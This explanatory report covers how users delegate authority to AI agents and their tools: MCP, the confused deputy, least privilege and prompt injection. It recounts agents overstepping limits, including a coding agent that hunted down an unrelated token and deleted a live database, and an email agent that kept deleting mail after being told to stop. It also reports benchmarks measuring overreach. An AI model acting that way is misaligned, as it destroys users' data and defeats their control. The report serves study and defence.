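# Delegating authority from users to AI agents and their tools

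## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools: functions or services, often from other companies, that read mail, take payments or write to a calendar. The person or organisation on whose behalf it acts is the principal. Asking an agent to do something also means letting it act in the principal's name, so somebody has to settle how much power goes over with the request and what happens when the agent tries to use more. Computer security has dealt with such questions since at least the 1970s under the name of access control. Most of the old vocabulary carries over to agents, though some of the old assumptions fail. (The law has its own notion of an agent, which bears on liability and not on how the software works.)

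Take a small errand. Ana asks an assistant to book a flight to Lisbon for at most €400 and add it to her calendar. Her sentence leaves a good deal open, so suppose that she and the assistant's settings together fix these terms:

- The assistant may make one purchase, of at most €400.
- It may create calendar events but not delete them.
- It may read mail only to find booking confirmations.
- It may send nothing.
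- All of this ends 24 hours after she makes the request.

Ana typed only the errand and the price limit. Somebody has to add the rest before any software can enforce it.

### From Ana to the airline

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, sorts the parties into five layers: the human user, the operator that configures the agent and supplies its credentials, the main agent that plans the task, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool endpoints that carry out the actions. Ana's request passes through at least four of them. She types into an app that a company operates. The app sends her words to a language model, the model's output calls for a flight search, and the app sends that call to a tool server, which contacts the airline.

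Many apps and tool servers talk to each other through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. In MCP's terms the app is the host, and inside it a client handles the connection to a server. Two messages matter here, both set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). With `tools/list`, the client requests the server's tools and gets back a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the expected parameters for each. The model picks one on the strength of that description and the user's prompt. The client then sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the arguments. For Ana's ticket the core of the message might be:

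```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "book_flight",
            "arguments": {"destination": "LIS", "price_eur": 389}}}
```

Since the protocol's July 2026 revision, each request also carries the protocol version and the identity of the client, meaning the software and not Ana (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The request may also include a credential. The message above does not include Ana's €400 limit, and a call for a €900 ticket would be just as well formed.

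Authority passes from one party to another several times along this route. Once Ana connects her card, mailbox and calendar, the operator holds credentials for them. When the client presents one of those credentials to a tool server, the server can act in her account too. The server may then use its own account with the airline. In that case, the airline sees a travel-software company and perhaps a passenger name, and cannot tell what Ana agreed to.

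### What Ana has handed over

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four words that everyday speech treats as interchangeable. Authority is everything a party may access and every effect it may cause. Ana has wide authority over her own accounts, so she can empty her mailbox or spend up to her card's limit. A permission is one specific operation that a policy allows, such as creating a calendar event. A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and the five terms above are Ana's grant. If the calendar belongs to her employer, the employer's rules also limit the grant. An approval is a person's explicit consent to one sensitive operation or to a wider grant.

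Suppose the cheapest ticket costs €420, which no permission covers. The assistant can ask Ana, and if she agrees, her approval extends the grant to cover the purchase. If it buys the ticket and tells her afterwards, that is overreach, even if she is delighted with the flight.

The list of tools available to an agent does not establish what the user has authorized it to do. A calendar server that offers a tool for creating events will probably offer one for deleting them, and the model sees both. A mail tool with a delete function can empty an inbox, whatever the user connected it for. MCP allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's credential covers, but does not require this, and hiding whole tools cannot set a price limit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the general point that a model can reason well without having any authority to act,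 and a weak model can hold broad credentials.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) deliberately leaves the gap open. Its architecture notes make the host responsible for handling the user's authorization decisions, and its overview says the protocol itself cannot enforce its principles of consent, including the principle that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". That "must" is in lower case, and the overview gives such words binding force only when they are capitalised. The binding page on tools uses a capitalised "SHOULD" to say that a human ought to be able to refuse a call. So whether anything stops the purchase of the €900 ticket depends on whoever built the app or the server.

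One permission check is rarely enough. Zhou and Zhang argue that every trust boundary needs its own decision, because a permission that is valid at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, Ana's assistant may read her booking confirmation, but it needs separate permission to send the confirmation to an online itinerary service, because that would disclose her booking to another company.

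### Acting for Ana and acting as Ana

An agent can use somebody's authority through impersonation or delegation. The usual definitions come from *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, an internet standard for exchanging one access credential for another within OAuth, the protocols through which people let one service use their account at another. Under impersonation, the service that receives the credential cannot distinguish the agent from the user, so there is no record of which one acted. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential shows that it is acting for somebody else. The difference matters mostly when something goes wrong. The standard also notes that an impersonating credential can be narrow, short-lived or valid for only one use.

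According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate their users, for instance by operating a browser in which the user is logged in, and outside services cannot tell that an agent is acting. *AI Identity* (2026) attributes this partly to applying OAuth to agents unchanged, which leads developers either to replay the user's token or to issue broad, permanent keys. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends a token that identifies both the user and the agent.

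*Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes users who paste their own access token into an agent's prompt. If Ana does this and an odd purchase turns up, the seller's log attributes it to her. She also can't revoke the assistant's access without revoking her own, because both use the same token.

### The confused deputy

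A program can misuse its authority on a stranger's behalf even when everybody has identified the program correctly. The classic case comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use in a file in SYSX, so the programmers gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write to files in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

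The code was correct until the programmers added the licence. After that, the compiler ran with authority from both the user and the licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The licence is an example of ambient authority, which applies because of who is calling, without the request naming it.

The problem was hard to patch. Checking for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in SYSX, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with good reason to write there. The programmers let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. At last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

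Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for that file to supply, and so cannot direct the debugging output there. Access lists, which record who may use what, do not give the same protection. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the belief that the two designs are formally equivalent a myth.

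If Ana gives her assistant her mail password and card number, it is in the compiler's position, with broad authority that applies to any request that reaches it. Under a capability design, she would give it one token for a single purchase of up to €400 and another for creating events, and no token for sending mail would exist. Zagidulin and Caballero favour this approach for agents, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not provide it by itself. MCP's guidance for servers that authenticate their callers is that an identifier the server gives the model, such as one for a shopping basket, "is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's rights on every call.

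Capabilities protect an agent less than they protected Hardy's compiler, though. The compiler's fixed code would use the right capability each time. A language model chooses which token to use after reading the text it is given, and someone who can write into that text may lead it to spend a valid €400 token on the wrong ticket. The token limits Ana's loss to €400, but she may still not get a seat to Lisbon.

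### Least privilege and complete mediation

Nearly all later work on this subject draws on two design principles that appear in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). The paper's opening example is an airline, where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his flights.

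Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justify it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than from attacks. For example, an assistant without permission to delete calendar events can't delete them by mistake.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. A component called the enforcement point must check each action before it takes effect and be able to stop it. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. For example, if the app checks Ana's terms on Monday morning and reuses the answer on Tuesday afternoon, the purchase goes through even though her 24-hour limit has passed. A check at login also cannot prevent the purchase of a second ticket. Surapani and colleagues therefore decide whether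 to authorize each tool call when it is made, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the session.

Under a third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule allows it, so it also refuses access in cases nobody anticipated. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all of these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, meaning that a design that violates one should be reviewed more closely.

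### What agents change

Least privilege only works if somebody knows in advance what the job requires. In a conventional system, programmers fix the sequence of calls, so the required privileges can be read from the code. An agent chooses the sequence as it works. Ana's assistant might buy her ticket from the airline, or from an agency that requires her passport number first. She gets the same ticket either way, but the two purchases disclose different information, and as Zhou and Zhang note, permission for one path need not cover another. A grant that fits only the first plan leaves the assistant stuck if the airline sells out, while a grant that covers every plan it might think of gives it far more privilege than the job requires.

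Windley (2026), in *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI*, describes the change as one from requests to goals. Roles and long-lived tokens define what an identity may generally do, and they work because organisations trust the people in those roles to use judgment. An agent needs authority for one purpose and a limited time, with a check at each step. Windley sees a refusal as useful feedback because the agent can change its plan in response. That seems right as long as every alternative route passes through the same check. Otherwise, a refusal can lead the agent to a route that avoids the check. Zagidulin and Caballero add that AI agents do not fear punishment, and that this fear is part of what keeps a human travel agent honest with a client's card.

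Timing is also harder to handle, because the assistant might reserve a seat in hour 23 that the airline charges for in hour 26. Zhou and Zhang count such delayed effects among the main difficulties, since checking the first call does not establish whether the later charge is still authorised.

Ana's request is also ambiguous. She doesn't say whether "at most €400" includes a suitcase, or whether it is for a one-way or return trip. "Add it to my calendar" could also lead the assistant to send a message through a tool with no "send" in its name, because many calendar services will email Ana's sister an invitation if the assistant lists her as a guest. Ana may not have a view on any of this until it comes up, so parsing her request better would only partly help.

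The most serious change is that an agent reads strangers' text in the same channel as its instructions. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve it for interview. David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy"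 and thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Ana's mailbox is a risk because anyone can send her a message that looks like a booking confirmation. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool endpoint is both something the agent needs authority to use and a source of unvetted text. They propose checking at each call whether the chain of grants from the user allows the action and whether the text that prompted it had the authority to do so. Under this check, the assistant can take a flight number from a message but cannot treat the message as approval for a second purchase.

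David C advises assuming that some injections will succeed and using ordinary, predictable software outside the model to limit what it can do. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule is attractively simple, and it would prevent an assistant that has just read a stranger's email from using Ana's card. But if applied strictly, it would also stop the errand almost at once, because the flight search results are text from another party too.

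## What has gone wrong when authority was handed over badly

An agent can misuse its authority even when no outsider's text has misled it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations and payments and track vehicles. No one had attacked the company or asked the agent to delete anything.

### PocketOS

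The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published his account the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system in which developers test changes. Crane gives this sequence:

1. The agent ran into a credential that did not match.
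2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It went looking for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one deletion request with the token. Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give it commands, carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

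The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the data that PocketOS's customers were using, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so those were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could still reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

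Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the afternoon before, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives the date as the 24th. Some reports give it as the 25th, including Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which mistakenly calls that day a Friday.

PocketOS got its data back, although some accounts of the incident end before the recovery. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Both men confirmed to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that the restoration took half an hour once they were in direct contact. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. In Railway's own account, *Your AI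 wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had spread to the backup records and made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", so PocketOS seems to have lost a weekend and some goodwill but no data.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect a master key, and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed. Crane's token covered his whole account, but Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

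They may both be right. As Abdelwahab describes them, workspace and project tokens are limited in where they work, but not in what they can do there. Most companies manage domains for their live site, so a token for that environment might also have been able to delete the live volume. Railway does have one option with separate permissions for different operations, but built it for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf.

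Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent quoted the rules back to him and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches what happened. Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing," and the episode does show that the rules were in place and nothing enforced them.

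A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. That would probably have worked, but only if the message had made clear that the volume held live data. If the agent believed it was deleting a staging volume, it might have described the request that way, and a busy developer might have approved it.

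Railway instead gave its API, which had deleted at once, the 48-hour undo period that its dashboard already had. It also now delays the deletion of backups. These changes would not have stopped the agent, but Crane could have reversed the damage himself on Friday afternoon.

Railway's own server for AI tools offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. This reduces what an agent can reach, but the agent can still choose the wrong target among the things it can reach. Abdelwahab's further claim that with this server "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, the Railway customer denseflux describes roughly this kind of mistake. The customer asked an agent to install a new program next to a live application. The agent created a new database for the program but connected the program to the live database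 instead, which overwrote the customer's data. The customer had no backup because their cheap plan did not include any. A token limited to that one project would not have helped, since the job involved setting up a database in the same place as the live one. The agent should have had permission to write to the new database but not to the live one.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, Summer Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

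The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and it filled the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenClaw then condensed the earlier part of the session so that it could keep going, a step called compaction. Yue says her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

Yue's screenshots, which Willison describes, show the agent running a command to move to the trash all mail older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it.

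Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that it deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The smaller figure fits the screenshots better, because the command spared recent mail and everything on the list. Mail services tend to keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover many of them.

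If Yue's diagnosis is right, compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it carried on after she told it three times to stop. The software may not have shown her messages to the model until a run of commands had finished, or the model may have seen them and continued anyway. Yue was not sure of the whole explanation. She had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

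The simplest missing limit was read-only access to the mail account. Yue had asked for suggestions, which the agent could have made without permission to delete anything. Even if it had then lost her instruction, it could not have deleted her mail. If she wanted it to carry out the deletions later, software outside the model could have held back each one until she approved it. She also needed a way to stop the agent from her phone that did not depend on the model reading a message.

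Afterwards the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. A rule in a memory file may survive compaction better than a line in a chat, but it is still only text for the model to read, and the agent still had the same access to the mailbox.

Enforced limits can fail too. Crane mentions a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Cursor has a Plan Mode that is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan, and a Cursor team member admitted to a critical bug in how the software enforced it. Engineers can find and fix a bug like that, but it is much harder to guarantee that a model will never lose or ignore an instruction.

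### Meta's support assistant

Crane and Yue had chosen to use an agent, but the Instagram users who lost their accounts in spring 2026 had not given anybody authority over those accounts. The agent belonged to Meta and acted with Meta's own power to change people's accounts.

In March, Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Attackers started support chats about other people's accounts and asked the assistant to link a new email address. The system then sent that address what they needed to set a new password. Meta's notice to users, *Notice of security incident* (2026), dates the break-ins to between 17 April and 31 May.

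The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force and the cosmetics chain Sephora. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers put pro-Iranian images on the first two. The attackers also claimed to have seized short account names that could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, which may be somewhat high. In *INCIDENT NOTIFICATION* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says it counted users whose password was reset through the tool, who had no two-factor login and whose account an intruder had probably entered. Some of them may have been recovering their own accounts, so Meta calls its count for Nebraska an upper bound. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026)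 relays a larger total from The New York Times of about 34,000 users affected, with roughly 20,000 accounts compromised. Two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, kept the attackers out even after a reset.

Meta told Nebraska that the AI assistant "functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in separate code, which failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. The attackers hardly needed to persuade the assistant. In the request that 404 Media quotes, the attacker supplies a username and a new address and says thank you. Willison (2026), commenting on that report, thought the attack barely counted as prompt injection. Support bots in general may still be as open to persuasion and trickery as human staff, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security.

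The evidence mostly supports Meta's explanation. A plain web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse, and a working check would have blocked the request however persuasive the attacker was. But Meta was explaining itself to a regulator, and it left out its decision to give a chatbot a function that was safe only while one check elsewhere worked.

The assistant was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. The remedy is to require proof that the requester owns the account before the assistant can change it. That will inconvenience some honest people, because many who need help have lost access to their old email address and will have to prove who they are another way.

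Meta switched off the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made everyone who might be affected pass a security check before logging in. It promised to fix the email check before bringing the tool back. Android Authority, citing the New York Times, adds that Meta kept the rest of its AI support running.

### Muse and the keyboard

It is harder to say whether the agent exceeded its authority in the case of Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto. In September 2026, Robb let Muse, Meta's new personal assistant, look after his Facebook Marketplace listings. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's reconstruction of what happened. When a buyer named Usman asked about a keyboard, Muse answered at once, agreed a price and sent him Robb's home address. Usman drove there with his wife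 and daughter and messaged that he had arrived. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", but Robb was out. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse apologised for having been "tied up". Robb knew nothing about the exchange, and Usman believed throughout that he was talking to Robb.

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but says he never gave Muse permission to send it to buyers. He also says Muse accepted low offers without asking him. In EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), however, Robb attributes the pickup to a standing setting for Marketplace messages and says he expected Muse to ask again before arranging a visit. According to 凤凰网's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), Meta's David Singleton said the company had looked into similar complaints and repeatedly found that Muse had followed users' direct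 instructions. While Meta was still investigating, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authorization it already had.

Muse later wrote "I never asked for consent", but that does not settle whether the setting already counted as consent. Meta's side has some merit, because people usually enter a pickup address so that buyers will know where to go, and a human helper told to deal with the messages might well have passed it on once the price was agreed. But the helper would surely have checked that Robb was going to be at home, and would not have told Usman that he was.

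The fault lies at least partly in a setting that covered too much. Robb could allow replies, but he seems not to have realised that a reply could commit him to a price and bring a stranger to his door. If Muse had needed separate approval to disclose the address or agree a time, Robb would at least have known that somebody was coming. If Muse had identified itself as an assistant, Usman might have asked to hear from Robb before setting out.

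### Why incidents cannot be turned into a rate

People with an audience made most of these cases public. Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. Yue's story spread because of her job, and Robb reviews technology for a living. The customer who lost a database to a wrong connection got only five replies on a support forum. Such losses are probably more common than the news suggests, but nobody knows by how much.

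The Instagram case is the only one with an official count of victims, because Meta filed breach notices with state authorities. We know about PocketOS and Yue's inbox because the owners decided to write about them. Given this difference in reporting, the published figures can't establish that attackers do far more damage than agents acting on their own, although they suggest it.

There is also no count of how often agents did the job properly. By the time of the Guardian's report, people had downloaded Muse 3 million times. One unwanted visitor in Toronto does not show how many sellers Muse served well, or how many had their address sent out and didn't mind. Goldman describes an AI executive, Bret Greenstein, whose agent arranged for a dry cleaner to collect some clothes, negotiated the time by email and watched the doorbell camera to confirm the pickup. An agent with that much access could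 do real harm, but incident databases will not count this case because no harm occurred.

Some incidents also look like the user's own actions. Railway's API handled the PocketOS deletion as it would have handled one from a developer's script. When denseflux asked for help, Railway's support bot answered that the company does not restore data after "user-initiated actions like this". A company that classifies agents' actions as user-initiated will have few agent incidents in its records.

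The databases also repeat mistakes from their sources. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with AI-generated text, lists "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. Incident reports are good evidence that a failure can happen and of how it happens. Researchers have to give many agents the same tasks to measure how often agents exceed their instructions.

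### Missing limits, case by case

Much of the coverage uses the word "rogue", but the incidents involve several different problems. At PocketOS, in denseflux's application and in Yue's inbox, the agent chose the harmful action and no outsider was involved. At Instagram, people set out to steal accounts and the assistant did as they asked. In the Muse case, the cause could be the agent's choice or the terms of the setting, depending on whose account is right.

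All of these incidents involved ordinary security faults. At PocketOS, the agent's choice triggered the deletion, but older faults determined how much it could destroy. A powerful token had been left in a forgotten file, where an intruder could also have found it, and the backups were stored beside the original data, where an employee's mistake could also have destroyed them. A better model might have made a better choice that Friday, but the token would still have been in the file, where another agent could find it.

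The table lists the limit that would most directly have prevented each harm.

| Case | What set off the harm | Fault that made it possible | Missing limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Agent's choice | Account-wide token in an unrelated file; instant deletion through the API | A token that could only change domains | A weekend of disruption; Railway recovered the data |
| denseflux's database | Agent's mistake | Live database within reach of a setup job; no backup | No permission to write to the live database | Live data overwritten |
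| Yue's inbox | Agent's choice, after it apparently lost an instruction | Power to delete mail for a job that needed only reading | Read-only access until she approved a deletion | Probably hundreds of emails deleted |
| Muse | Disputed: agent's choice or a standing setting | One setting that covered replies, prices and visits | Separate approval to disclose the address or arrange a visit | Home address disclosed; a wasted trip for the buyer |
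| Instagram support | Attackers | No working check on the new email address | Proof that the person asking controls the account | About 20,000 accounts compromised |

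## How often agents go beyond what they were told to do

Researchers measure how often agents overstep by giving them tasks in a sandbox, a set of imitation services with no real mail or money. Deciding what counts as overstepping is the hard part. If a token or policy sets the limit, software can check each action against it. But Ana's typed request states one price and doesn't list forbidden actions, so someone has to decide beforehand what it rules out.

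### A contract for each task

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, write an "authorization contract" for every task in their test, AuthorizationBench. A contract has three parts:

- the instruction, in the user's words
- the completion criteria, of which the agent must meet at least one
- the out-of-authorization actions, which the instruction did not permit

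For Ana's errand, the instruction would be her sentence. The completion criterion might be that she has a ticket to Lisbon for at most €400 and a matching calendar event. The forbidden actions might be buying a more expensive ticket and emailing the itinerary to her sister. In one of the actual tasks, a user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix, so it completes the task but also oversteps.

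A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the record of each run and decides whether the agent took any of the listed actions. In slightly simplified notation, the overreach rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{o \in O_i}\ g(o, T_i, E_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of runs and *O<sub>i</sub>* is the list of forbidden actions for run *i*. *T<sub>i</sub>* is the record of what the agent did, and *E<sub>i</sub>* is other evidence, such as the files it left behind. The judge's verdict *g* is 1 if the agent took action *o* and 0 if it did not. Because the formula takes the maximum, a run with several forbidden actions counts only once, and a run in which the agent deletes one advertising email counts as much as one in which it empties a bank account. Objectionable actions that nobody listed do not count, so Ana's assistant would pass under the contract above if it bought her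 travel insurance.

Nothing in the sandbox blocks the forbidden actions, and the agent can always finish the task without them. It can also write to a simulated user, who refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes but doesn't give warnings unprompted. The rate therefore measures how often agents take forbidden actions when only the user's wording restricts them. A working enforcement point would stop some of those actions.

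Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In their opening example, which closely resembles the case of Summer Yue's inbox, an agent deletes mail when the user asked only for suggestions. They built a task from each case, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to make 242 more, for a total of 286. Every task contains something that pushes the agent to overstep, such as a vague instruction, an expired instruction left in its memory, or a permitted route that takes more steps than the forbidden one. In 118 of the tasks, the pressure comes from text written by an attacker, such as a forged approval.

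### One run in five

Zhang and colleagues found that agents went beyond what they were told to do in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and connects it to tools), for a total of 24 configurations.

GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its instructions least often, at 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 did so most often, at 26.6%. Both ran in the same harness at high effort, so the gap is due to the model. The harness mattered less, with average rates between 18.1% and 19.7% across harnesses.

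Agents overstepped about as often when they finished the task as when they failed. They did so in 19.1% of completed runs and, on the published counts, in 106 of the 537 others (19.7%). Across the 24 configurations, the correlation between completion and overreach was zero. In one unfinished run, the user wanted this quarter's target figure from a workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps before completing the task.

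More reasoning did not reliably reduce how often agents went beyond their instructions. The overall rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

Agents were not reliably more careful when overstepping would do direct harm. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether overstepping would do such harm, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it would not. A gap of that size could easily be chance, given how much the results varied from pair to pair.

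Surprisingly, across 87 pairs comparing benign with malicious pressure, agents overstepped more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%). The difference went the same way for all four models. One plausible explanation is that developers train models to distrust planted commands, while a vague request or a convenient shortcut contains nothing obviously suspicious. The result doesn't show that attacks are less dangerous, because the attacks tested were fixed texts, and a real attacker can keep rewriting a message until it works and choose the action that does the most damage.

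Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If overreach occurred independently in about 19% of runs, nearly half of the 720 combinations of task and configuration would have had at least one overreach in three runs, but only 24.3% did. An agent that oversteps on a task tends to do so again on the same task, which suggests that it has misread the limit rather than overstepped at random. This consistency makes it more useful to test an agent before trusting it, although one run without overreach still proves little.

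### Asking first

In 31.8% of runs, the agent consulted the simulated user before completing the task. It overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs where the agent consulted the user after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

Agents should probably ask more, but this figure is only an association, because nobody assigned some agents to ask and others not to. Some tasks make the limit easier to notice, and an agent that notices it may both ask about it and respect it. The adjustment accounts for broad domains such as travel and finance, but not for differences between individual tasks.

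The timing of the questions is a bigger problem. The agent asked the user something in 313 of the runs with overreach, but in 214 of those it asked only after the first forbidden action, too late to prevent it. The 313 would include a run in which an assistant bought Ana a €420 ticket against her instructions and then asked whether she wanted a window seat.

An experiment could settle the matter by requiring the agent to ask the user before the risky step in a random half of the runs. It would also need real people, because the simulated user answers at once and always refuses the wrong proposal, while a person who has already seen ten prompts that morning may approve the next one without reading it.

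### Whether abler models overstep more

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the zero correlation above. The study collected 25,207 runs from 13 models on 648 tasks, each offering a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs, but it is also able to search the private sales history and a manager's mailbox to make the draft richer.

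Across the 13 models, those that completed more tasks also tended to overstep more often, with a correlation of 0.858. The models that completed more than 90% of tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it completed 27% of the tasks.

That last model explains much of the disagreement. A model that can barely operate the tools will neither finish the email nor get into the manager's mailbox. Cao and colleagues included several such models. In AuthorizationBench, three of the four models finished about 95% of tasks, so the models differed little in ability and a correlation would have been hard to detect.

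Other results from Cao and colleagues fit this reading. When they compared individual runs, adjusting for model family and domain, success had almost no link with overreach (an odds ratio of 1.02, where 1 means none). Six models with nearly equal success rates, between 90% and 93%, had overreach rates that covered the whole range from 43% to 61%. When they put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into a heavier framework that separates planning from execution, its overreach fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of runs without overreach that succeeded also fell, from 94% to 23%.

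So a model seems to need some ability before it can overstep much, but beyond that point ability does not determine whether it will. Neither study gives reason to expect that greater ability alone will keep models within their limits.

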